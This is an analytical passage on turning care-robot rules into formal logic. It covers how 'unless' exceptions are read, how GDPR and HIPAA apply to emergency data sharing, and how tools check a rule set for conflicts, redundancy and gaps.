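The ALMI prototype is a TIAGo robot made by PAL Robotics. The project chose its two uses with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps someone cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds a person on the floor or a fire breaks out. Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
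|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

R1 requires the robot to tell the user about a meal within ten minutes of the scheduled time. If the user is doing something the robot should not interrupt, the robot postpones the reminder. The rule sets no limit on the delay, so the robot can comply without ever giving the reminder. That could be serious for a user who needs the robot's help to remember meals.

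R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, whatever the user wants. Ignoring the user's wishes is easier to defend here than after a fall, since a fire can also kill the neighbours. But the rule applies to any smoke alarm, with no step to confirm that there is a fire. A robot that helps people cook will probably hear some alarms caused by burnt food, and R2 requires it to call each time.

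The four-minute ban on calling in R3, the fall rule introduced earlier, may also apply to an unconscious person. The rule causes another problem for a conscious person, because in Getir Yaman and colleagues' formal model the robot reads the measure as soon as the trigger occurs. Suppose a woman refuses a call, tries to stand, feels her hip give way and asks for help a minute later. R3 still forbids the call for another three minutes, because the robot has already read her answer. The rule needs a way for a later "yes" to end the ban. The ban can also clash with R2 if a smoke alarm sounds while it is in force.

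After the four minutes, R3 requires nothing until the robot detects a person on the floor again. If the software reports each fall only once, a woman who refused help at noon could still be lying there at six, and the rule would not require the robot to ask again. A designer could repeat the detection every few minutes, but asking that often would bring back the problem of pressing someone until they give up a sound refusal.

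None of the three rules has a fallback. If the phone line is down, the robot breaks R2 or R3. Adding an "otherwise" clause that requires a loud alarm would at least give someone nearby a chance to hear.

### One rule with two meanings

A single exception is easy to interpret. Feng and colleagues replace "unless" with "and not", so the main part of R1 becomes "when MealTime and not userOccupied then InformUser within 10 minutes". Rules with several exceptions are harder to interpret.

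Rule S5 in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* has three. It tells the robot in the diabetes rehabilitation centre what to do at mealtime if a patient is not yet ready to eat:

- The robot reminds the patient to eat.
- *Unless the patient is asleep:* it gently wakes them within five minutes, or alerts a nurse if it cannot.
- *Unless the patient is in REM sleep,* the stage with the most vivid dreams: it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
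- *Unless the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia,* or dangerously low blood sugar: it alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient is awake, not ready for lunch and at risk of hypoglycaemia. Whether the robot must alert a nurse depends on how the exceptions combine, although many readers would expect the last exception to apply and require the alert.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* defines "*O* unless *C* in which case *P*" as *(¬C → O) ∧ (C → P)*. If *C* is false, *O* applies, and if *C* is true, *P* applies. For a longer rule, it places each exception inside the previous one:

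*if C₀ then (O₀, unless C₁ in which case (O₁, unless C₂ in which case (O₂, …)))*

On this nested reading, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. Let *A* mean that the patient is asleep, *R* that they are in REM sleep and *H* that they are at risk of hypoglycaemia. For a patient who is not ready to eat, S5 becomes:

1. *¬A* → remind the patient.
2. *A ∧ ¬R* → wake the patient.
3. *A ∧ R ∧ ¬H* → let the patient sleep and inform a nurse.
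4. *A ∧ R ∧ H* → alert a nurse.

*H* appears only alongside *A* and *R*, so the risk of hypoglycaemia makes a difference only during REM sleep. A patient who is awake gets a reminder.

Getir Yaman and colleagues' translation tests the exceptions in reverse order and stops at the first one that is true. On this last-exception reading, S5 requires the robot to alert a nurse if *H* is true; otherwise, to let the patient sleep and inform a nurse if *R* is true; otherwise, to wake the patient if *A* is true; and otherwise, to remind the patient. One of the paper's examples confirms this order. A firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. The translated rule checks the temperature first, so if it is above 35°C and nobody is nearby, the drone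 need not do anything, whereas the nested reading would require the alarm.

The two readings give different results for two of the six possible kinds of patient:

| Patient | Nested reading | Last-exception reading |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, not at risk | Remind | Remind |
| Awake, at risk | Remind | Alert a nurse |
| Asleep but not in REM, not at risk | Wake | Wake |
| Asleep but not in REM, at risk | Wake; alert a nurse if this fails | Alert a nurse |
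| In REM sleep, not at risk | Let sleep, inform a nurse | Let sleep, inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep, at risk | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

The software that enforces S5 uses the nested reading, so the awake patient at risk gets only a reminder. Another rule covers low glucose, but only if the patient asks for food outside mealtimes. The robot can also alert staff to abnormal smartwatch readings, which might protect the patient in practice, though S5 does not require these alerts.

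The nesting may be deliberate, as it is in a rule about exercise that has the robot suspend a session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem. The researchers wanted the robot to check for problems only after encouraging the patient, to avoid needless interruptions. As a result, a patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee is given the next exercise. The case for nesting is weaker in S5, because an awake patient can raise their blood sugar by eating when reminded, but one who is confused or has no appetite may not eat. Four academic experts reviewed the rules and generally found them correct, but readers cannot tell from the English wording of S5 which reading the robot will use.

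### Choosing a reading

The meaning of "unless" does not settle the matter. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* mentions in a footnote that the brackets could go the other way:

*if C₀ then ((O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁), unless C₂ in which case O₂)*

Under the same definition of "unless", this version gives *O₂* whenever *C₂* is true, whether or not *C₁* is, which is the last-exception reading. The two papers could therefore share a definition of "unless" and still differ on how to treat the awake patient.

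Both readings give the same result in every case of the curtain rule, the standard example in this field, because the robot opens the curtains both by default and in the last exception, for a distressed user. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, use a version in which the robot also warns a distressed user before opening them. In this version, a user who is dressed but distressed gets a warning only on the last-exception reading. Casadei and colleagues describe that reading in words, as the last clause whose condition holds, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions, as in the other reading.

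Calinescu and colleagues let the "outermost" true exception decide, which matches the last-exception reading. This reading seems the better default for emergencies, because an urgent exception at the end of a rule always takes effect. The exceptions are then ranked like the lists in the previous section, with the most important one last.

A rule with exceptions can still go wrong, as the panel's fall rule shows. Under that rule, the robot makes a video call, unless the user is undressed (voice only), unless the user refuses (no call), unless the refusal makes no sense or the user does not answer (call). If each exception applies only within the one before it, a refusal counts only when the user is undressed, so a fully dressed woman who clearly refuses gets a video call anyway. If the last applicable exception decides the outcome, the robot respects her refusal. But if she is undressed and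 unconscious, the final "call" then replaces "voice only", and nothing in the rule keeps the camera off.

Splitting the rule would solve both problems. One rule could cover whether to call and another whether the camera may be on, so that an exception to the first would leave the second in force. Rule writers who want nesting can show it with the curly brackets that Getir Yaman and colleagues' language provides to mark the response an exception modifies. A panel could also ask for a table of every combination before it approves a rule. The table for S5 would have six rows, and a nurse who read the second could object before the robot was used with patients.

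## Turning data protection law into rules a robot can apply

A robot that calls for help also discloses personal data, and legislators have already decided when that is lawful. A panel can revise its own rule about falls when a nurse finds a case the rule handles badly, but it cannot change the law. Legislators wrote the law for people to apply, using terms such as "necessary" and "incapable of giving consent", so engineers have to work out which of these conditions a robot can check.

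### What European law allows

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR; EUR-Lex, 2016), the European Union's main data protection law, places duties mainly on controllers, the people or organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. For a care robot, the controller is usually the company or care service behind it. The law exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so it may not apply to a daughter who checks her mother's robot camera, but it does apply to a company that stores the video.

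Four articles matter most after a fall:

| Article | Main requirement | Consequence for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Collect data for stated purposes, use only what those purposes need, and delete them when no longer needed | A fall alert should leave out last month's exercise record |
| 6 | Have a legal ground for every use, such as consent or someone's vital interests | The controller must know its ground before the robot sends anything |
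| 7 | Be able to prove consent, and make it as easy to withdraw as to give | If the user agreed by voice, "stop sharing" must also work by voice |
| 9 | Do not use health data unless one of ten exceptions applies | Health data need an exception here as well as a ground under Article 6 |

The GDPR also helps determine whether news of a fall is itself health data, which a vague privacy guideline leaves open. It defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. A message that a named woman is lying unresponsive in her bathroom almost certainly fits this definition. A call for help therefore usually needs an exception under Article 9, even if the robot sends no medical record.

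One exception is explicit consent. Another is vital interests, the ground for using personal data to protect someone's life. Article 6 has a vital-interests ground too, but Article 9 adds a condition for health data: the person must be "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". As a formula:

*shareHealth → explicitConsent ∨ (incapable ∧ lifeAtRisk ∧ necessary) ∨ otherException*

Vital interests can therefore justify sharing an unconscious woman's health data with an ambulance crew, but not if she is awake, is able to decide and refuses, however ill she is. ICO's *Vital interests*, the UK regulator's guidance on the equivalent British provisions, says so directly. Its example is an employer who calls an ambulance for a worker unconscious from an allergic reaction and tells the crew about the worker's health. The guidance generally limits vital interests to matters of life and death,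 which would exclude a suspected broken wrist. It also excludes cases where a less intrusive step would reasonably protect the person.

A designer might try to avoid Article 9 by having the robot send only an address and a request for a visit. The vital-interests ground in Article 6 does not mention capacity, but Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)* argues that a capable person's refusal normally rules out that ground too, even if the controller thinks sharing is sensible.

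Sharing the data may still be lawful after the refusal, because Article 9 has a separate exception for providing health care. The exception requires a basis in law or a contract with a health professional, and someone under a duty of secrecy must be responsible for the data. A care service might use it to pass a robot's readings to its own nurse without relying on consent. Member states may add their own conditions for health data. A designer therefore needs to know which country the robot will be used in and who operates it before writing the rule.

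Silence does not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. If the robot asks "Shall I call?" and hears nothing, it has no consent, though vital interests may apply if the user is unconscious. Asking for explicit consent to emergency disclosures at setup would cover many falls. But the user can withdraw that consent at any time, and saying "call nobody" after a fall may well withdraw it. If the user is too confused to decide, vital interests may apply, so the legal answer depends on the user's capacity, which a robot cannot diagnose.

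The robot may also have collected the data for another purpose, such as adjusting her exercises. The ICO's *Vital interests compatibility condition* explains a UK provision for reusing data in emergencies. The provision has a high threshold, and the controller still needs a lawful basis for the new use. Naming emergency care as a purpose at setup is simpler than relying on this provision.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would add exceptions to Article 9 of the GDPR for some uses of data in AI systems and for identity checks under a person's own control. The proposal leaves the vital-interests exception unchanged, so the answer for a competent person who refuses would stay the same. Programmers should still record which version of the law each rule encodes, so they can find the affected rules after an amendment.

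### What US law allows

The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to "covered entities", mainly health-care providers and insurers, and to contractors that handle data for them. These rules cover a hospital's robot but usually not one that a family buys from the manufacturer, though other laws may apply.

Providers may generally share information for treatment without asking the patient. A patient can request a restriction, but Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules, confirms that the provider usually does not have to agree. Even after agreeing, the provider may share the restricted information if the patient needs emergency treatment and the treatment requires it. The provider must then ask the recipient not to pass it on. This rule closely matches variant (d), in which someone refused, before the emergency,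 to share health data.

Another provision lets a covered entity disclose health information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to help. The rule, as in force in August 2026, appears in *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. According to HHS, the US health department, recipients can include family, friends and caregivers, and the provider does not need the patient's permission.

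This provision does not require the patient to be incapacitated, so it can cover a competent patient who objects. It permits disclosure but does not require it, so a nurse who respects the patient's refusal does not violate the provision. Any disclosure under it must also be consistent with other law and standards of ethical conduct.

The US rules also treat a patient's silence differently when a provider wants to tell relatives or others about the patient's condition. Under GPO (2020), a printed edition of the regulations, the provider may tell them if the patient is present and capable and has had a chance to object but hasn't. If incapacity or an emergency prevents the patient from answering, the provider decides whether disclosure is in the patient's best interests, according to HHS's *When does mental illness or another mental condition constitute incapacity*.

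| The person | EU law on health data | HIPAA, for a covered provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Agrees | The robot may share what the explicit consent covers | The provider may share |
| (b) Refuses and is competent | Vital interests do not apply; the health-care exception might | The provider may share for treatment or to avert a serious and imminent threat |
| (c) Cannot answer | Vital interests apply if her life is at risk and sharing is necessary | As in (b); the provider may also tell family if this is in her best interests |
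| (d) Refused earlier, unconscious now | As in (c), on the wording of Article 9 | Emergency treatment overrides an accepted restriction |

In variant (d), Article 9's test is whether the person can consent now, and it does not mention earlier refusals. How it applies to someone who refused with exactly this emergency in mind is therefore open to dispute. Both laws mostly grant permissions here, so a designer can usually honour such a refusal without breaking either, though other duties of care may apply.

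### Contextual integrity in temporal logic

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor would break the norms of medicine by passing it to the patient's employer. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

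Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed the theory in temporal logic in 2006. Their model is a history of messages between agents who have roles. A positive norm describes a kind of message that is allowed, and a negative norm states a condition that a certain kind of message must meet. Each message must satisfy at least one positive norm and all the negative ones.

A positive norm for a care robot could allow it to send health data about person *q* to recipient *r* if:

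*inrole(r, nurse) ∧ (¬withdraws(q) S consents(q))*

The operator *S* means "since". The second part is true if *q* consented at some point and has not withdrawn it since. Suppose a patient consents at 9 a.m. and withdraws consent at 2 p.m. A message to the nurse at noon satisfies the norm, but one at 3 p.m. does not. If the patient consents again at 4 p.m., later messages satisfy it. The formula captures the right to withdraw in Article 7, including the provision that withdrawal does not make earlier sharing unlawful.

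A second positive norm could cover emergencies:

*inrole(r, paramedic) ∧ incapable(q) ∧ lifeAtRisk(q)*

Since a message has to satisfy only one positive norm, a paramedic can now receive data without consent. The emergency norm would have no effect if the programmer had written the consent requirement as a negative norm, "no health data without consent", because every message would then have to meet it. The two versions give different results when a patient is unconscious and cannot consent, although both sound like fair paraphrases of the law.

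Temporal logic can also express duties that arise after a disclosure. The formula *□(emergencyShare → ◇inform(q))* means that after every emergency disclosure, somebody eventually informs the patient. As with emergency protocols, the duty needs a time limit, because without one no finite record can prove a breach, since somebody could still inform the patient later.

### HIPAA as a set of logical clauses

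Henry DeYoung, Deepak Garg, Limin Jia, Dilsun Kaynar and Anupam Datta extended this approach in 2010 to all the parts of HIPAA that govern the transmission of information. Their logic, PrivacyLFP, adds ways to represent the purpose of a disclosure, real time, and clauses that refer to other clauses. It needs the last feature because one section of a regulation often allows whatever another section allows. Writing the clauses in the logic also exposed ambiguities in the law.

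In a simplified version of this style, the provision on serious threats becomes:

*covered(p) ∧ believes(p, necessary(m, t) ∧ serious(t) ∧ imminent(t) ∧ canHelp(r, t)) → mayDisclose(p, r, m)*

Here *p* is the provider, *r* the recipient, *m* the message and *t* the threat. The regulation puts the whole judgement, including *serious(t)*, inside the brackets of the belief. This matters for fall detectors, which raise false alarms. A hospital that reports a fall in good faith acts lawfully even if the patient had only dropped the watch. If *serious(t)* were outside the brackets, the same honest mistake would break the law.

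A computer can look up whether *p* is a covered provider, but not whether a belief is held in good faith. eCFR presumes good faith if the belief rests on actual knowledge or on a credible statement from someone with apparent knowledge or authority, but it doesn't mention sensors. A hospital would be in a stronger legal position if the robot alerted a nurse, who then formed the belief.

### The GDPR as obligations and permissions

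The DAPRECO knowledge base, which Livio Robaldo and colleagues published in 2020, encodes the GDPR in 966 formulas. They use input/output logic, in which each rule is a pair. If the first part is true, the second follows as a duty, a permission or a classification. Simplified examples for a care robot are:

| Kind of rule | If this is true | This follows |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | The data reveal *q*'s health status | They count as health data |
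| Obligation | The controller relies on *q*'s consent | It must be able to prove that *q* consented |
| Permission | *q* is incapable of consenting, *q*'s life is at risk, and using the data is necessary | It may use *q*'s health data |

The word "reified" in the logic's name means that its formulas treat events and states as things they can refer to. The formulas can therefore represent a patient's consent to exercise monitoring on Monday separately from the same patient's consent to emergency calls on Friday, which a single yes-or-no variable called "consent" would merge. Withdrawing one consent then leaves the other in place.

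Keeping permissions separate from obligations avoids the mistake in the wearable monitor's deontic model, where a patient's agreement to share data created a duty to share it. The base contains 76 permissions and 271 obligations. The other 619 formulas are constitutive, so most of the work of encoding the law went into defining what its terms cover.

### Device regulation for exoskeletons

An exoskeleton's maker must also satisfy the law on medical devices before selling it. EU Regulation 2017/745 sorts devices into classes by risk, and its requirements depend on the class. Under one rule, active devices that treat a patient by giving or exchanging energy normally belong to class IIa, which covers low-to-medium risk:

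*active(d) ∧ therapeutic(d) ∧ exchangesEnergy(d) → classIIa(d)*

An existing encoding of these requirements for exoskeletons uses PSOA RuleML, a language for logical rules and facts. It links the classification rules to the conditions for sale, which for class IIa include a technical file, quality assurance and 64 essential requirements. It adds 12 requirements from the EU's machinery directive, because an exoskeleton is also a machine. A manufacturer ticks off requirements in a spreadsheet, and a script turns the ticks into facts. Queries about whether the EksoLegs exoskeleton belongs to class IIa and whether it may go on sale both return yes.

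These rules can put a general case and its exception in separate categories, so a device never matches both. This avoids the disputes that "unless" clauses cause over the order in which rules apply. The approach works well here because a device's purpose and paperwork are fixed before sale, unlike a person's consent and consciousness, which can change within a minute.

If a manufacturer ticks a safety requirement that the exoskeleton doesn't meet, the software's "yes" follows logically from a false fact. The answer also concerns only the sale of the device, so an exoskeleton can pass every check and still send its wearer's heartbeat data to someone who has no right to it.

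### Rule S3 and the unlisted paramedic

The rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* has a much shorter privacy rule, S3. When someone asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares them by default. If the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised, the robot instead withholds the data and explains why. With *G* for "the patient has consented" and *U* for "the person asking is authorised", the robot shares the data exactly when *G ∧ U* is true.

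Suppose a patient with diabetes collapses and an unlisted paramedic asks the robot about medication. *U* is false, so the robot refuses and politely explains why. Adding ambulance staff to the list would not help if the patient never consented, because *G* would be false and the robot would refuse even a listed doctor. European law allows disclosure to save the life of someone who cannot consent, so S3 is stricter than the law when delay is most dangerous.

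The omission is less serious in a rehabilitation centre than in a home, because a nurse can probably give the paramedic the patient's file. The robot can also alert staff, although the alert reveals something about the patient. If a designer copied S3 into a robot for people living alone, both safeguards would be missing.

S3 also has smaller faults. It requires the robot to share "the data" with an authorised person, although Article 5 limits sharing to what is necessary for the purpose. A physiotherapist who asks about yesterday's exercises may not need the glucose readings. The robot's explanation for refusing can also reveal information. A visitor who hears "The patient has not agreed to share her heart readings with you" learns that the robot monitors her heart. "I can't discuss anyone's data with you" would be safer.

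One of the experts who reviewed the rules saw the consent clause as a legal requirement, while two thought it preserved the patient's autonomy. The researchers followed the first expert and classified the clause under privacy and explainability. The choice affects how an emergency exception should work. If consent is only a legal condition, a lawful exception removes it and nobody owes the patient anything more. But if consent protects her autonomy, the robot has overridden her wishes even when the exception is lawful, and she should be told.

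### An emergency exception with a log

Hospitals often handle this problem with "break-glass" access. Staff can open a record they normally may not see, but the system logs the access and somebody reviews it later. eCFR's *Security and Privacy* requires US providers to have both a procedure for obtaining electronic health information in an emergency and a way to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it.

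A repaired S3 could read:

```
IF dataRequested THEN ShareNeededData
UNLESS (NOT consentGiven OR NOT requesterAuthorised)
    IN WHICH CASE WithholdData AND ExplainBriefly
UNLESS (userIncapable AND lifeAtRisk AND responderVerified
        AND (NOT consentGiven OR NOT requesterAuthorised))
    IN WHICH CASE ShareEmergencySummary AND LogAccess
        AND NotifyReviewer
```

The last line of the emergency condition is redundant on the nested reading of "unless", which this robot's software uses. On the last-exception reading, without that line, an authorised nurse who also counts as a responder would get only the summary during an emergency, even though she could see the needed data just before it. With the line included, both readings give the same result.

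| Person asking | Patient | Original S3 | Repaired S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised nurse | Has consented | All requested data | Data needed for the task |
| Unlisted paramedic, verified | Unconscious, life at risk | Nothing | Emergency summary |
| Authorised doctor, verified | Unconscious, life at risk, never consented | Nothing | Emergency summary |
| Unlisted paramedic, verified | Awake, competent and refusing | Nothing | Nothing |
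| Neighbour | Unconscious, life at risk | Nothing | Nothing |

The fourth row follows the limit on vital interests in European law, but a US hospital could lawfully choose otherwise. In the last row, the robot should still call for help under its separate emergency rule.

A clinician should choose the contents of the summary in advance. For a patient with diabetes, it might include medication, allergies and the latest glucose reading, but not exercise history or video. The patient could also forbid all emergency sharing at setup. The programmer would then add *NOT emergencySharingForbidden* to the emergency condition.

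Two more rules make sure that someone acts on the log:

```
when LogAccess then ReviewAccess within 24 hours
    otherwise NotifyPrivacyOfficer within 1 hour
when UserRecovers and emergencyAccessUsed
    then InformUser within 1 hour
```

Each log entry should record who asked, what the robot sent and when, and which readings made it treat the patient as incapable and in danger. The reviewer can then tell a justified disclosure from one caused by a sensor fault. The log also helps the controller demonstrate compliance under Article 5 and answer a patient who asks who has received her data, as Article 15 entitles her to do. Because the log itself contains health data, it needs a deletion date and its own access rule.

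Review may deter curious staff who could lose their jobs, but it won't deter a stranger who tricks the robot and leaves. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) lists attacks that could exploit an emergency exception, including replaying recorded voice commands to assistants that don't check who is speaking and feeding a robot false sensor data. Someone who made the patient seem unresponsive and claimed to be a paramedic could satisfy the whole condition.

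The robot therefore needs more evidence than a uniform or a confident voice before it sets *responderVerified* to true. The emergency service could issue a one-time code when the robot calls, which the crew would read out on arrival. This fails if a neighbour made the call or the network is down. The robot could then connect the paramedic to a remote nurse who can approve access. In case nobody answers, the designers must decide in advance whether it is worse to give a stranger a list of allergies or to keep that list from a real paramedic. Disclosure seems the better default for a few facts that could prevent a fatal mistake in treatment, but a patient who is hiding from a violent relative might reasonably choose to withhold even those.

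### People, inferences and words the rules miss

S3 has one consent variable, for one patient, but a robot's sensors record whoever is nearby. The rehabilitation robot counts exercises with its camera, which may also film other patients. In a home, the camera might film a husband, a cleaner or a grandchild. These bystanders are identifiable, so the GDPR protects them too, and the patient's consent does not cover them.

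The contextual-integrity logic can represent this, because it can check the norms for every person *q* whom a message concerns. A video of a fall with two visitors in the background then has to pass three checks. This is hard in practice because the robot has to detect the visitors and find out what each has agreed to. Recognising their faces to protect their privacy would mean collecting biometric data, which Article 9 also restricts. Blurring everyone except the patient, or sending a voice message instead of video, avoids most of the problem.

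During an emergency, Article 6 allows using one person's data to protect another person's life. The ICO advises controllers to use a different ground if one is available, such as legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh the bystander's rights against the need to use the data. A robot could reasonably send a paramedic a live picture that happens to include a visitor, but keeping the recording would need a much stronger justification.

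Wearable robots raise a different problem because, as Natividad and Yeow point out, they necessarily collect intimate physiological data. An exoskeleton has to measure its wearer's movements to assist them, so a wearer who refuses all data collection cannot use the device. The wearer's choice is therefore about which data leave the device and what others can infer from them.

Rules that label data by type can miss such inferences. Suppose a patient lets a gym see "training data" but keeps "medical data" private. A month of falling walking speed and growing asymmetry between the legs may reveal that a neurological illness is getting worse. The label says "training", yet under the GDPR's definition the figures may well be health data because of what they reveal. Barth and his co-authors included rules for this, which state that anyone who knows certain attributes can work out another:

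*{walking speed, leg asymmetry} ⟹ worsening illness*

A programmer can then forbid any message from which the recipient could infer a forbidden fact. But someone has to list the possible inferences, and machine learning may find new ones after the robot is on sale. Many inferences are also only probable. If a drop in walking speed indicates illness in 60% of cases and new shoes in the rest, the designers need to decide how probable illness must be before sharing the speed counts as revealing it. A strict threshold could stop the robot from sharing almost any movement data, including data a physiotherapist needs.

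The legal terms are even harder to encode. "Necessary" appears in most of the exceptions, and its meaning depends on the alternatives available at the time. When a paramedic finds an unconscious patient with diabetes, sending her current glucose reading may not be necessary, because the crew can measure it within seconds. Sending her medication list may well be necessary, because no quick test will show what she took that morning. But this becomes doubtful if her sister is in the room and knows the list.

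Applying the US phrase "serious and imminent threat" also requires judgement. HHS leaves the assessment to health professionals and says it would not second-guess their good-faith beliefs. A robot is not a health professional, so its makers cannot assume that a regulator would also defer to its threshold.

Engineers can replace a legal term with a measurable proxy, such as "no response for 60 seconds and a heart rate below 40". This proxy would miss a dying patient whose heart rate is 110, and it could wrongly flag a trained athlete who is asleep with a heart rate of 38. Proving that the robot follows the proxy therefore does not prove that it follows the law.

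It is safer to leave the term undefined in the formal rule and let a person supply its value. The robot would send an on-call nurse the question "Is this patient's life at risk?", with only the readings needed to answer it. Sending the question also discloses health data, so the controller needs a legal ground for consulting the nurse. The health-care exception may provide one if the nurse belongs to the service caring for the patient. A family that bought its robot in a shop may have no such service. If so, it would have to arrange one before an emergency or rely on the proxy.

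## Finding contradictions and gaps in a set of rules

A set of rules can fail even if every rule in it looks sensible. One panel member writes a rule about consent and another writes one about fire, and the two may clash only when someone who has refused help is lying in a room that is filling with smoke. Software can search for such situations before anyone builds the robot. It looks for four faults:

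| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Conflict | There is a situation in which the robot cannot obey every rule |
| Redundancy | Deleting a rule would not change what the robot may do |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something the panel wants to prevent |
| Over-restriction | The robot cannot obey every rule and also do something the panel wants it to do |

The software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. It can find insufficiency only if the panel also writes down its concerns, meaning behaviour that the rules should prevent, and over-restriction only if the panel writes down the robot's purposes.

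Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restriction with two rules about a fallen user. The robot must call support within 10 minutes of the fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so a team that wants it to stay for at least half an hour must change a rule. They illustrate redundancy with a duty to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. This duty adds nothing if other rules already require the robot to announce the opening at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the announcement. If the 20 minutes became 40, the duty would no longer be redundant.

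Some conflicts are unavoidable whenever a rule takes effect. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives an abstract example with three rules, which could take this form in a care robot:

- After a fall, alert the user's daughter within five minutes.
- After alerting the daughter, send her a photo within five minutes.
- After a fall, send no photo for ten minutes.

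The photo is due within ten minutes of the fall, while the ban still applies, so the robot breaks a rule every time someone falls. This conflict is called vacuous because the robot can obey all three rules only if nobody ever falls. A situational conflict arises only after a particular series of events, such as a refusal followed by a smoke alarm.

### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a timed version of the notation communicating sequential processes (CSP). CSP describes a system as processes that take part in events, and the event "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The SLEEC-TK toolkit automates the translation.

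Once a rule's trigger occurs, its process allows only behaviour that satisfies the response. With one tock per second, the process for R2, the ALMI robot's fire rule, allows at most 120 tocks between a smoke alarm and a call to emergency support. The process for R3, the fall rule, allows at most 240 tocks before the call, and it allows no call if the person on the floor does not assent.

FDR, a program that searches all the behaviours of such processes, runs two of them in parallel. An event that appears in both rules can occur only when both processes allow it. Another process stores the robot's readings, so that both rules use the same value for whether the user assents. FDR then looks for a deadlock, a state in which no event can occur and time cannot pass. R2 and R3 can deadlock because R2 does not let time pass its deadline until the robot calls, and R3 blocks the call. FDR reports the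 events that led to the deadlock.

FDR also reports states in which time can pass but nothing else can happen, and some of these reports are debatable. In one example, a drone's battery is critically low while a person is nearby. One rule requires the drone to fly home and another requires it to sound an alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues count this as a conflict because each rule's process blocks the other response while it waits for its own. If the rules are read as ordinary English, however, the drone could obey both by sounding its alarm on the way home. Rule writers should therefore check whether a reported conflict comes from the rules themselves or from their translation into processes.

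To find redundant rules, FDR checks whether one rule already forbids everything that another forbids. For example, if one rule requires an alarm to sound within two seconds, a second rule that only requires it to sound eventually is redundant.

Checking rules in pairs keeps each search small. The ALMI robot's 39 rules form 741 pairs, and FDR can skip any pair that has no event in common. But checking pairs can miss the combined effect of several rules. In the daughter example, it would show that the two photo rules clash if an alert follows a fall, but not that the remaining rule makes this happen after every fall. The method also does not check for insufficiency or over-restriction.

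### Checking the whole set

LEGOS-SLEEC, the software that Feng and colleagues built, translates all the rules together into first-order logic, which can make statements about every event of a certain type. R2 and the refusal part of R3 become:

- For every smoke alarm *a*, there is a call *c* with *time(a) ≤ time(c) ≤ time(a) + 2*.
- For every fall *f* at which the person does not assent, there is no call *c* with *time(f) ≤ time(c) ≤ time(f) + 4*.

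The software then asks whether any history, meaning a sequence of timed events and readings, makes a list of statements true. It can detect most faults by changing the list:

| Fault | Statements | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, and "this rule takes effect" | No history fits |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, and "the robot breaks this rule" | No history fits |
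| Over-restriction | All the rules, and a purpose | No history fits |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, and a concern | Some history fits |

If no history fits, the software produces a proof and highlights the parts of the rules that the proof used. If the rules are insufficient, it shows a history in which the robot obeys every rule but the feared behaviour still happens.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the software must look for a past after which every possible future breaks a rule. Every time limit covers an unbroken stretch of time, so the software can instead check whether bans cover all the time left for a required action. If they do, a conflict is certain. This check misses conflicts in which no required action is blocked when the rule takes effect, so a set may still have situational conflicts even if the software finds none.

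The order of repairs matters too, because a conflict can hide other faults. The three rules about the daughter, for example, permit no history that contains a fall. If the panel is concerned that the robot might leave a fallen person alone, the software will find no permitted history in which this happens and will report no insufficiency. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* therefore recommends removing vacuous conflicts first, then situational ones, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancies last.

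### A refused call and a smoke alarm

Suppose the robot detects a woman on the floor at minute 0 and she refuses a call. R3 forbids calling from minute 0 to minute 4. If a smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*, R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if R2's whole interval lies inside R3's, which happens when the alarm sounds between minute 0 and minute 2 (*a* ≥ 0 and *a* + 2 ≤ 4).

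| Alarm at minute | R2 requires a call by minute | Can the robot obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 5 | Yes, by calling between minutes 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 6 | Yes, by calling between minutes 4 and 6 |

An alarm at exactly minute 2 is a borderline case. Feng and colleagues count the last instant as part of the ban, so the rules conflict. In tock-CSP, the ban ends with its last tock, so the robot can make the call.

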